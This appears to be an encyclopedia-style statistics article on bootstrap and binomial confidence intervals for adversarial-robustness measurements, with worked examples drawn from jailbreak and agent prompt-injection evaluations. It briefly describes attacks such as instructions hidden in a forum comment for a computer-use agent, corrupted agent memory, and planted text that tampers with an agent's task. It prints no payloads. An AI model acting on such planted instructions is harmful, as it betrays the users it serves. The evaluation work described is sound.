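# Bootstrap confidence bounds on worst-case adversarial robustness

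## Adversarial risk, attack suites and bootstrap intervals

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The subject developed around image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted label. It now also covers language models, where rewording a request can draw out an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. To measure robustness, an evaluator runs one or more attacks on each input in a sample and counts the failures. Because the failure rate comes from a finite sample, many evaluators put an interval around it. One common tool is the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The evaluator resamples the original sample many times by computer and records how much the failure rate varies.

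The bootstrap works well for an ordinary average. Worst-case robustness is harder because the attacker picks the most damaging option available, so the reported number contains a maximum. If the evaluator also picks the best of several models, it contains a minimum as well. The reliability of a bootstrap interval around such a number depends on whether the maximum and the minimum are each taken before or after averaging over inputs.

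### Inputs, perturbations and attacks

An input is one item drawn at random from the population of cases that the model has to handle: a photograph, a question, a request. An allowed perturbation is a change to the input that the evaluator permits the attacker to make. Leaving the input alone counts as one such change. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed perturbation that makes the model fail, and robust accuracy is one minus this. Write $f$ for the model, $X$ for the random input, $\Delta(X)$ for the set of its allowed versions, and $\ell(f,x')$ for a score that equals 1 if the model fails on $x'$ and 0 otherwise. Then

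$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(X)}\ell(f,x')\Big].$$

The maximum of a set of zeros and ones is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1, so averaging this maximum over the inputs gives the share of inputs that an ideal attacker could break.

An evaluator testing a classifier that labels small photographs of animals might let the attacker shift each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and count any label other than the true one as a failure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls a search for any wrong label untargeted, and a search for one chosen wrong label targeted. In that paper "worst case" means the attacker's worst case, the wrong label that is hardest to reach, but here it always means the defender's. The paper also points out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change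 on the other 20% of images. Adversarial risk therefore includes ordinary errors and can never fall below the ordinary error rate.

For a language model, the perturbations can be rewordings of a question. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark of exam-style medical questions, without the answer options. It got 59.9% right. They then reworded the questions, for instance by putting the patient's story in the first person or adding a sentence of urgency and anxiety. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Li and colleagues treat the rewordings as everyday variation between users, not as attacks, but an evaluator can use them to study adversarial risk by asking whether *any* of them leads to a wrong diagnosis. The input is then the question, and the allowed perturbations are the rewordings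 that keep the clinical facts. The sample's failure rate starts at 40.1%, the error rate on the original questions. The study also tested deleting the symptoms, which the evaluator would have to exclude because it removes clinical facts needed for the diagnosis.

Measuring adversarial risk also requires deciding what counts as failure. In jailbreaking, where an attacker tries to make a model comply with a harmful request, a judge, either a person or a second model, often makes this decision. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. More test inputs would not correct this error. An interval around a measured rate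 applies to failures as the judge records them, and the rest of this discussion treats the judge's labels as correct.

An attack is a procedure that searches the allowed versions of an input for one that makes the model fail. Most attacks are heuristic, so they can miss such a version even when one exists. An attack suite is a fixed list of attacks, all run on every test input. Fixing the list matters because Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks built on independent data from attacks tuned on the same prompts later used to compute the success rate. The definitions below assume that the evaluator chooses the list before drawing the test inputs.

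### An invented data set

All the worked examples use the same made-up evaluation. An evaluator draws 1,000 inputs and runs four attacks on each input against a single model.

| Attack | Inputs broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 440 | 0.440 |
| B | 455 | 0.455 |
| C | 455 | 0.455 |
| D | 390 | 0.390 |
| At least one of the four | 480 | 0.480 |

Attacks B and C break mostly the same inputs. Both succeed on 435, B but not C succeeds on 20, and C but not B succeeds on another 20. Together they break 475 inputs, and A and D add only 5 more. All four attacks fail on the remaining 520. B and C have equal success rates in the sample, and some examples will assume they are also tied in the population.

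### Three quantities that share a name

Papers on robustness often report an attack success rate, but evaluators compute that rate in several ways, each with a different estimand, the population quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a published comparison reported success rates of 0.89 for one jailbreaking method and 0.31 for another. For the first method, a prompt effectively counted as broken if any of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the second method's rate was based on one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the two rates are little help in judging which method is better.

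Let $Z_k(X)$ equal 1 if attack $k$ succeeds on the input $X$, and 0 otherwise. Suite risk is the probability that at least one attack in the suite succeeds on a random input:

$$R_{\text{suite}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k Z_k(X)\big].$$

The maximum is taken for each input before averaging, so the most effective attack can differ from input to input. A hospital or bank about to deploy the model would want this number because a real attacker can try every attack on the list and needs only one to succeed. The estimate is 0.480 in the invented data.

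Strongest-attack risk reverses the order. The evaluator first averages each attack over inputs and then takes the largest of the averages:

$$R_{\text{strong}}=\max_k \mathbb{E}\big[Z_k(X)\big].$$

Here the estimate is 0.455, from B or C. This quantity suits someone who expects attackers to commit to a single method, such as a jailbreak template that circulates online and that users paste in front of every request. A defender deciding which known attack to patch first would also use it. Chouldechova and colleagues list both quantities in their catalogue of estimands as "Top 1" and "Best 1", and note that authors have used "Top-1" for each.

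Strongest-attack risk cannot exceed suite risk, since the suite breaks every input that the best single attack breaks. Suite risk cannot exceed adversarial risk, and the difference, called the attack gap, consists of failures that every attack in the suite missed. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which announced a tool for combining attacks in the CleverHans software library, describes the extreme case of the difference between strongest-attack risk and suite risk. In this case, each of $n$ attacks breaks exactly one of $n$ test examples, a different one each time. Every attack, including the strongest, then has an error rate of $1/n$, but an attacker who picks the best attack for each example breaks all of them.

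*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the per-example figure as strictly more useful, though it concedes that the strongest attack often comes very close to it in practice. The 2.5-point gap between 0.455 and 0.480 is similarly small. The choice between the two figures still matters a good deal for the interval. Once an evaluator has marked each input as broken or not, suite risk is a plain average and therefore the safe case for the bootstrap, whereas strongest-attack risk remains a maximum of averages however the data are arranged.

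The last of the three brings in a choice of model. Min-max risk is the smallest value, over the models or settings in a set $F$, of the largest risk over attacks:

$$R_{\text{minmax}}=\min_{f\in F}\,\max_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z_k(X;f)\big],$$

where $Z_k(X;f)$ records whether attack $k$ succeeds against model $f$. A developer with several defended versions of a model, or a dial that sets how strict a filter is, wants to know what worst-case risk the best available choice achieves.

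Readers who know the field from its training methods may expect a minimum everywhere. Researchers usually write adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked versions of its own training data, as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(X)}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x')\Big],$$

with $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for a smooth training loss. The minimum belongs to the search for $\theta$. Once training is over and an evaluator tests the finished model on fresh inputs, $\theta$ no longer varies and there is nothing left to minimise. Evaluating one fixed model, as in the invented data, therefore involves no outer minimum, whatever procedure produced the model. A minimum comes back only if the evaluator compares several models or settings on the test data and reports the lowest worst-case figure among them. Note also that the training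 problem has its maximum inside the average, like suite risk, while in min-max risk the maximum is outside.

### The percentile bootstrap, step by step

The naive bootstrap here means resampling the test inputs and computing an interval from the results, without correcting for the maximum or the minimum.

1. Lay out the outcomes as a table of zeros and ones with 1,000 rows, one per input, and four columns, one per attack.
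2. Draw 1,000 rows at random with replacement. Some rows turn up twice or more, and about 37% do not turn up at all. Each row stays whole, so that the overlap between B and C carries over into the new table.
3. Recompute the reported number exactly as before. For suite risk, count the rows that contain at least one 1. For strongest-attack risk, average the four columns and take the largest average, whichever attack it now comes from.
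4. Repeat this some 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

For suite risk, the bootstrap result can be predicted without resampling. Each redraw consists of 1,000 independent draws, each with probability 0.48 of being "broken", so the broken count varies around 480 with a standard deviation of about 15.8. The percentile interval runs from 0.449 to 0.511. The Wilson interval for a single proportion, which contains the true rates under which the observed count would be unsurprising, has the same endpoints to three decimal places.

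The evaluator cannot draw new samples from the population, so the bootstrap redraws from the sample as if it were the population, in the hope that the redrawn estimates scatter around 0.480 roughly as estimates from new samples would scatter around the true suite risk. Percentile intervals also assume that this scatter is close to symmetric. The basic bootstrap interval instead reflects the percentiles around the estimate, which gives a lower end of $2\times 0.480-0.511=0.449$ and an upper end of $2\times 0.480-0.449=0.511$. For suite risk, the two intervals are the same. They differ when the redrawn estimates are lopsided or sit systematically above the original estimate, and a difference is a reason to examine the bootstrapped statistic more closely.

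An interval's quality depends on its coverage, which is how often it contains the estimand over repeated samples. Coverage is a property of the procedure, not of any one result, since the interval from 0.449 to 0.511 either contains the true suite risk or does not. A two-sided 95% interval with ends $L$ and $U$ should satisfy $\Pr(L\le R\le U)=0.95$ for the estimand $R$. A one-sided 95% upper bound needs only $\Pr(R\le U)=0.95$, and the evaluator takes it from the 95th percentile of the redrawn values, which is 0.506 for suite risk. Someone certifying a model usually cares about the upper bound, because understating the risk is the more serious mistake. A two-sided interval can have the right coverage and still have an unreliable upper end. If it lies wholly above the truth in 1% of samples and wholly below it in 4%, its coverage is 95%, but its upper end is too low 4% of the time instead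 of the intended 2.5%.

Checking an interval's coverage requires knowing the true value, which evaluators of real models do not know. *ReplayAudit* (2026) gives an example of such a check from a neighbouring field, the auditing of outsourced model training, where an auditor re-runs a sample of training steps to catch tampered ones. The paper compares the exact detection probability for each of 1,134 configurations with a 95% Wilson interval from 500 simulated trials, and 1,118 of the intervals (98.6%) contain the exact value. The intervals are therefore conservative on average, but coverage could still be poor for a few configurations.

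### What evaluators report in 2026

Many recent papers report a separate interval for each attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which studies attacks on models that take both images and text, reports Wilson intervals from 100 trials per target model. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper's own best attack succeeds 70.0% of the time (60.4% to 78.1%) and an earlier method 20.0% (13.3% to 28.9%). These intervals are far enough apart to leave little doubt about which attack is stronger. Against Gemini-3.5-Flash, however, the four attacks succeed 85%, 84%, 81% and 81% of the time. The interval around the highest rate, 76.7% to 90.7%, treats that attack as if the evaluator had chosen it in advance. A reader who takes 85% as the model's worst case is therefore using an interval for a single attack to describe strongest-attack risk.

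When the same queries are run repeatedly, the effective number of trials is uncertain. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) measures how well language agents answer queries under one adversarial condition, so its estimand contains no maximum. GPT-5's accuracy drops from 65.1% to 18.2%, with a Wilson interval of 17.2% to 19.2% that counts 587 queries run ten times each as 5,870 trials. If the ten runs of a query always agreed, the margin would have to be about 3.1 points instead of 1.0. The correct margin lies between these values, depending on how alike the runs are. *The Great Pretender* (2026) similarly counts 1,000 jailbreak prompts run with five random seeds as a nominal 5,000 trials.

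*ARMOR++* (2026), which studies attacks on fake-image detectors, avoids the problem. It runs each attack with three seeds, takes a majority vote for each image, and applies the Wilson formula to the 713 images of one test set and the 693 of another. The majority vote makes the estimand unusual, because an image that falls to only one of the three seeds counts as a survivor. The results can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can try three times. *ARMOR++* also reports a one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of images that withstand the attack. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which works from exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least the stated coverage for independent trials.

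Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, come closest to measuring suite risk. They hide instructions in a forum comment that an AI agent reads while operating a computer, and count each of 50 cases as broken if any of up to ten attempts succeeds. The rate is therefore an average over cases of the worst result on each, as a defender would want. It is 54% on Claude Opus 4.6 (Wilson interval 40.4% to 67.0%) and 24% on Claude Opus 4.8 (14.3% to 37.4%). But the attacker uses what it learned on earlier cases in later ones, so the cases are not independent draws, and Xiong and colleagues rightly call their intervals nominal. They might prefer Wilson to the bootstrap because of results like the one on Gemini 3.5 Flash, where a fixed, hand-written attack broke none of the 50 cases. Every bootstrap resample would also contain 50 zeros, so the percentile interval would run from 0 to 0, while the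 Wilson interval extends to 7.1%.

Two benchmarks use the bootstrap, and both resample whole cases. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies five ways of corrupting an agent's long-term memory. It resamples cases because queries share scenarios and so are not independent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success ranges from 31.7% to 70.4% across the five types of corruption. The average is 58.8%, with an interval of 55.9% to 61.8%. That narrow interval describes the average over attack types, so it suits a summary of the benchmark better than a worst-case claim.

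Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, test planted text that tampers with the task an agent is doing. They resample their 90 cases with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the attacks on a case together, and average the success rates for five models. Without a defence, the average is 17.0%, with an interval of 13.3% to 21.1%. A separate table counts the cases that at least one attack breaks, leaving out attacks that combine several kinds of persuasion. On average over the five models, that is 51.4 of the 90 cases, or 57%. The interval is for the 17.0% figure, but the 57%, which comes from largely the same runs and is more than three times as large, is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

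The same paper's results can be used to compute a rough min-max figure. They cover seven kinds of attack on each model without a defence, and the highest success rate among the seven is 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, 28.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 26.7% for Kimi K2.5, 16.7% for GLM-5 and 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The min-max figure is the smallest of these, 13.8%. It is rough because not every case supports every kind of attack. Someone choosing among the five models might well quote it, but the bootstrap intervals that Zhang and colleagues report do not apply to it, because they describe averages over all five models.

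## Counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds

Suite risk takes the maximum over attacks for each input, which reduces the four columns of the invented table to one. Each input then has a single outcome, $Y_i=\max_k Z_k(X_i)$, and the estimate is the mean of 480 ones and 520 zeros, or 0.48.

### Why the bootstrap works for suite risk

A population mean is linear in the distribution of inputs. Say 60% of the photographs that a classifier has to label show daylight scenes and 40% show night scenes, and the suite breaks 40% of the daylight scenes and 60% of the night scenes. Suite risk is then $0.6\times 0.40+0.4\times 0.60=0.48$. If the mix changes, suite risk moves along a straight line between 0.40 and 0.60. For any two populations $P$ and $Q$ and any share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

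$$R_{\text{suite}}(\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q)=\lambda R_{\text{suite}}(P)+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{suite}}(Q).$$

A maximum taken after averaging breaks this rule, because a different attack can take the lead as the mix changes.

Linearity makes the bootstrap's imitation of sampling a faithful one. Write $\hat R$ for the estimate and put a star on anything that belongs to a resample. The real error and its imitation are

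$$\hat R-R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i-R),\qquad \hat R^*-\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i^*-\hat R).$$

Both are averages of independent terms with mean zero, so they have nearly the same distribution. Given the data, the number of broken inputs in a resample is exactly binomial, so the earlier interval, 48.0% plus or minus 3.1 points, could be computed without resampling. The bootstrap understates the variance by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average, a shortfall of 0.1% for 1,000 inputs and 2% for 50.

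This argument holds however strong the attacks are. If the evaluator had run only attack D, the weakest of the four, the result would have been 39.0% plus or minus 3.0 points. That interval does not overlap the one for the full suite, but both are valid because they estimate different quantities. A weak suite gives a valid interval around a number that is too low to describe the model's adversarial risk.

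The argument holds only if every input faces the same fixed procedure. The procedure can include randomness, such as a random starting point, as long as each input gets its own independent draw. But an evaluator who studies the 520 survivors and writes a fifth attack to defeat them has fitted the procedure to this sample. The extra failures are real, but the new rate probably overstates how often the five attacks would break fresh inputs. Running all five attacks on a new sample would solve the problem. An attacker that uses what it learned on earlier inputs, as in the computer-use experiments of Xiong and colleagues, also violates the condition.

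### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, a suite commonly used to test image classifiers, meets this condition. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it as a fixed set of four attacks. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, use different losses, but both repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the model's loss and then trim the result back into the allowed range. FAB looks for the nearest image that gets a different label, and Square Attack tries random changes to square patches without using the model's gradients. The settings stay the same across datasets, models and types of perturbation. This was intended to avoid tuning, but it also keeps the procedure fixed, as the interval requires.

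AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The paper gives two reasons for mixing different kinds of attack. Some classifiers defeat one attack almost completely while another still works well, and attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. Attacks B and C in the invented data are a small example of the second reason.

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, with more than 120 evaluations at the time. In its software documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues print the log of a short demonstration that runs only two of the four attacks on 50 images. The model mislabels 4 images before any attack. APGD-CE then breaks 19 of the remaining 46, and APGD-DLR breaks 1 of the remaining 27. The 26 survivors give a robust accuracy of 52% and a suite risk of 48%, the same as in the invented data. With only 50 images,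 however, the percentile interval for the risk runs from 34% to 62%.

Each attack in the log runs only on images that are still unbroken. This saves computing time and leaves suite risk unchanged, since a second success on a broken image adds nothing, but it leaves the later attacks' success rates on the full set of images unknown. APGD-DLR's 1 in 27 is its success rate on images that had already withstood APGD-CE. On all 50 images, counting the 4 initial errors, its rate could be anything from 10% to 48%, depending on how many of the other 19 images it would also have broken. An evaluator who also wants strongest-attack risk has to run every attack on every image.

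The full AutoAttack remains the leaderboard's standard test for this kind of perturbation. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that give the same output every time for the same image, run no optimisation loop when classifying, and have gradients that are generally non-zero. They argue that other defences often just make gradient-based attacks harder. They also welcome attacks designed for a particular model, partly because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

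RobustBench therefore lists each model's robust accuracy against AutoAttack and its lowest known robust accuracy against any attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the top model scores 73.71% on both measures when the attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8/255. The second model scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first, but other attacks bring it down to 73.10%. An interval around 73.10% is sound only if the researchers who found those attacks did not tune them on the test images, and readers cannot check that from the table.

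The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the top model's robust accuracy has a sampling margin of about 0.9 percentage points. The third- and fourth-place models, at 71.59% and 71.07%, differ by less than that. But all the models are tested on the same images, so a fair comparison resamples the images and recomputes both models' accuracies each time. The third-place model's lead of 52 images would then exceed the margin on the difference if the two models had different outcomes on fewer than about 700 images.

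### When no attack succeeds

The bootstrap interval shrinks to a point at zero whenever no attack in the suite succeeds, as it would have for the hand-written attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash, because resampling cannot produce a failure that the sample does not contain. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an AI agent. The paper examines whether permissions that a user granted during earlier, harmless tasks later help the attacker. It measures how much attack success changes over 508 cases once the agent has built up such permissions, and computes intervals by resampling whole attack targets 2,000 times. The success rate rose by 35.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (interval 30.6 to 39.5). For Claude Sonnet 5, no attack succeeded with or without the stored permissions,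 and the table lists the interval as "Degenerate". The paper sensibly treats that zero as an observation and makes no claim about its precision.

The table's entry for Llama 3.3 70B is also doubtful, although it looks normal. The rise is 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.1. No attack succeeded without the stored permissions, so the rise is just the success rate with them, or two successes in 508 cases. If the cases are independent, an exact 95% interval reaches 1.4%. The bootstrap interval is too short at the upper end, which is the end that matters for safety.

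There is a simple exact bound for a clean result. If the true suite risk is $p$, the chance that all $n$ inputs survive is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the bound for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If there are 0 failures in the 520 inputs, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The rule of three, a shortcut that uses $3/n$, gives 0.58%.

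The invented evaluation also has 520 survivors, but the bound does not apply to them. The evaluator selected them by removing every input that failed, so they contain 0 failures by construction. The correct count is 480 failures in 1,000 inputs.

### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals in small samples

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse at zero because it measures the spread differently. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, a paper on supervising coding agents, note that its two ends are the values of $p$ that solve

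$$(\hat p-p)^2=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. The right-hand side uses the spread that estimates would have if the true risk were $p$. The bootstrap uses the spread at $\hat p$, which is zero when $\hat p$ is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval also considers each possible $p$ in turn, but with exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the risk at which a count as low as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the risk at which a count as high as the observed one would.

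For 480 failures in 1,000 inputs, the three methods agree to within about a tenth of a point. They come apart when failures are few. Because the number of broken inputs is binomial, their coverage can be worked out exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the truth. With 50 inputs and a nominal 95% interval, the results are:

| True suite risk | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
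|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| 2% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

At a true risk of 2%, a sample of 50 contains no failures 36% of the time, and the bootstrap then gives a risk of zero. Larger samples help only if they contain more failures. With 1,000 inputs and a true risk of 0.1%, a sample contains no failures 37% of the time, so the bootstrap does no better. The Wilson interval's coverage is a little below 95% in both rows, consistent with Dinu and Zeba's warning that it is only approximate. At a true risk of 2%, however, the interval misses only when a sample has three or more failures, and it then overstates the risk.

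According to Kaur, the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic language model, reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. For this failure rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.33% to 3.09%, the Wilson interval is 0.48% to 3.09%, and the percentile bootstrap interval is 0.30% to 2.44%. Clopper–Pearson is the safest choice for an upper bound on a rare failure because its coverage is guaranteed. Wilson gives narrower intervals and is adequate for most published rates.

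### How much a clean result proves

An upper bound of 0.57% may be reassuring or useless, depending on how rare the feared failure is. Kaur measures the evidence by comparing two hypotheses, a failure rate of $p$ and a rate half as large. A clean result on $n$ inputs multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

The table gives Kaur's results for 520 inputs, with the evidence converted from bits into the factor by which the odds fall.

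| Higher failure rate $p$ | Chance of a clean result at rate $p$ | Fall in the odds of the higher rate | Clean inputs needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

A clean run on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.01%. How much evidence is needed also depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs the odds to fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean inputs for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

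Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. For 520 inputs, the two are equally informative when $p$ is about 0.13%. A single failure is more informative at lower rates, and a clean result at higher ones. At 1%, by Kaur's figures, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Both results are evidence for the *lower* risk in that case, because a 1% rate predicts about five failures in 520 inputs.

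So far, $p$ has been the rate at which the chosen attacks succeed. A weak suite keeps $p$ low for safe and unsafe models alike, so its clean results are weak evidence that a model is safe. Kaur measures this with two success rates, one against an unsafe model and one against an acceptable one. If an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% against the acceptable one, a failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, a ninefold change in the odds. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits. To estimate the rate against an unsafe model, an evaluator needs a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well the attacks work on them.

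The bound also holds only for the population the inputs represent. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within a benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18 on a measure based on shared vocabulary, compared with 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Without an assumption linking the two populations, finding no failures in one does not bound the failure rate in the other. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble actual attackers' requests.

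### Inputs that come in groups

Test inputs often share an origin. An evaluator may write ten versions of each request, or generate a whole benchmark from a few dozen templates. If the model fails on one version, it is more likely to fail on the others, and the nominal number of inputs then exaggerates how much the sample contains. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

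where $m$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Suppose the 1,000 invented inputs were really 100 requests in ten versions each. With $\rho=0.1$ the design effect is 1.9, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 4.3 points. If all ten versions always stood or fell together, the margin would be 9.8 points, as for 100 inputs.

The bootstrap handles groups easily if the evaluator resamples whole groups. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, which studied harmless rewordings and typing errors. They expanded one dataset from about 14,200 questions to 204,200 by adding such variants. They computed one score for each original question together with its variants, then resampled those scores. They point out that drawing single variants and then reassembling the groups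 could duplicate some variants and lose the original question. For suite risk, this would also bias the result downwards, because a group with missing variants has fewer chances to contain a failure.

The right group to resample is not always obvious. Pan and colleagues resample whole cases in their MemForm benchmark, but their 1,016 cases come from only 235 scenario families. Resampling families would be safer for an average over all five types of memory corruption. With about 4.3 cases per family, a correlation of 0.1 between cases in the same family would widen the interval by roughly 15%.

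When some cases have more versions than others, the evaluator must also choose which failure rate to estimate. Dinu and Zeba distinguish a rate that pools all attempts from one that gives every case equal weight. If one case has 91 versions, all broken, and nine other cases have one unbroken version each, the pooled rate is 91% and the equal-weight rate is 10%. Resampling whole cases works for either rate, as long as the evaluator recomputes the same one each time. But it doesn't make up for having very few cases. If every case has the same failure rate, the interval again shrinks to a point, which Dinu and Zeba warn is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

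The bootstrap steps given earlier also keep the outcomes of different attacks on one input together. An evaluator who stores the results as four separate columns might instead resample each column on its own. This keeps the success rates of the individual attacks but scrambles which inputs they break, so the resampled attacks behave as if they were independent. The share of inputs broken by at least one attack then centres on

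$$1-0.560\times 0.545\times 0.545\times 0.610\approx 0.899.$$

The resulting 95% interval, from about 88% to 92%, lies far above the observed 48.0%.

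## The risk of the strongest single attack

To estimate the risk of the strongest attack, the evaluator averages each attack's results over the inputs, then takes the largest average. The naive bootstrap works for each average on its own, so the difficulty comes entirely from taking the maximum.

The same order of operations applies when an attacker has to settle on one change before seeing the input. A jailbreak suffix pasted after every request is an example, and so is a fixed rotation applied to every photograph. Write $\delta(X)$ for the input after the change $\delta$, and $D$ for the set of changes open to the attacker. The risk is then

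$$R_{\text{univ}}=\sup_{\delta\in D}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,\delta(X))\big],$$

where the supremum is the maximum, or the value that the risks approach if none of them attains it. The set $D$ may be a short list, like the rows of a results table, or a continuous range, like all rotations between −30 and 30 degrees.

### Where a maximum has a kink

Suppose attacks B and C in the invented data have the same population rate, 0.455. If a sample puts one of them one point too high and the other one point too low, the largest rate rises by one point, whichever attack is overestimated. With an average, reversing every error would reverse the effect. The maximum has a kink at the tie, like $|x|$ at zero, and no straight line approximates it there.

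Directional derivatives describe such a kink. Let $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K)$ be the true success rates and $\phi(\theta)$ the quantity of interest, here the largest of them. The function $\phi$ is *Hadamard directionally differentiable* at $\theta$ if a small step in any direction $h$ changes it at a definite rate, even when the direction wobbles slightly as the step shrinks. In symbols, there is a continuous function $\phi'_\theta$ such that

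$$\frac{\phi(\theta+t_nh_n)-\phi(\theta)}{t_n}\to\phi'_\theta(h)$$

whenever the step sizes $t_n$ shrink to zero from above and the directions $h_n$ approach $h$. The definition allows for wobble because sampling error does not follow one fixed direction as the sample grows. For a maximum, the wobble makes no difference, since changing every rate by at most some amount changes the largest by at most that amount.

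The function is *fully* differentiable if $\phi'_\theta$ is also linear, so that opposite directions have opposite effects and the effects of two directions add. The example of B and C clearly fails this test.

The derivative of a maximum is easy to find. Attack A trails the leaders by 1.5 points. If no rate moves by as much as 0.75 points, A cannot catch up, so for small enough steps only the tied leaders matter. Writing $M$ for the set of leaders,

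$$\phi'_\theta(h)=\max_{k\in M}h_k.$$

The derivative is therefore the largest change among the tied maximisers. If only one attack attains the maximum, the derivative is that attack's own change, which is linear, so the maximum behaves locally like an average.

### Why the naive bootstrap fails at a tie

The central limit theorem says that the scaled errors of the success rates, $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta)$, approach a vector $G$ of jointly normal variables. The delta method carries this over to a function of the rates:

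$$\sqrt n\,\big(\phi(\hat\theta)-\phi(\theta)\big)\to\phi'_\theta(G).$$

Textbooks usually state the delta method for differentiable functions. Shapiro (1991) and Dümbgen (1993), in *On nondifferentiable functions and the bootstrap*, independently showed that a directional derivative is enough. For the tie between B and C, the limit is $\max(G_B,G_C)$, which is not normal and has a mean above zero.

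The bootstrap does not reproduce this distribution. Fang and Santos (2014) prove the general result in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*. If $G$ is Gaussian with mean zero and the bootstrap works for the individual rates, then the naive bootstrap is consistent for $\phi(\hat\theta)$ if and only if $\phi$ is fully differentiable at $\theta$. Consistency means that the redrawn errors, $\sqrt n(\phi(\hat\theta^*)-\phi(\hat\theta))$, converge to the same distribution as the real errors as the sample grows. A corollary is that the naive bootstrap is inconsistent if the limiting distribution of the estimate is not normal.

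To see why, write $G^*$ for the fresh error that a redraw adds to the error $G$ already in the sample. The redraw starts from the estimated rates, so it measures the change from $G$ to $G+G^*$:

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\phi(\hat\theta^*)-\phi(\hat\theta)\big)\approx\phi'_\theta(G+G^*)-\phi'_\theta(G).$$

If the derivative is linear, the two terms in $G$ cancel and leave $\phi'_\theta(G^*)$, which has the right distribution. Otherwise, the result depends on the error in this particular sample.

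Two evaluators could follow the same procedure, testing the same tied attacks on separate samples from the same distribution, and get different bootstrap distributions. In one sample, B leads C by a wide margin. B then also leads in nearly every redraw, and the redrawn errors look like those of a single attack, centred on zero. In the other sample, B and C come out level, so each redraw picks whichever happens to score higher in it, and the errors centre above zero. More data would not make the two bootstrap distributions agree, because the lead shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. Dümbgen formalized this by showing that the bootstrap distribution converges to a *random* distribution.

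His results also imply a criterion for when the randomness disappears. The distribution of

$$\phi'_\theta(G+h)-\phi'_\theta(h)$$

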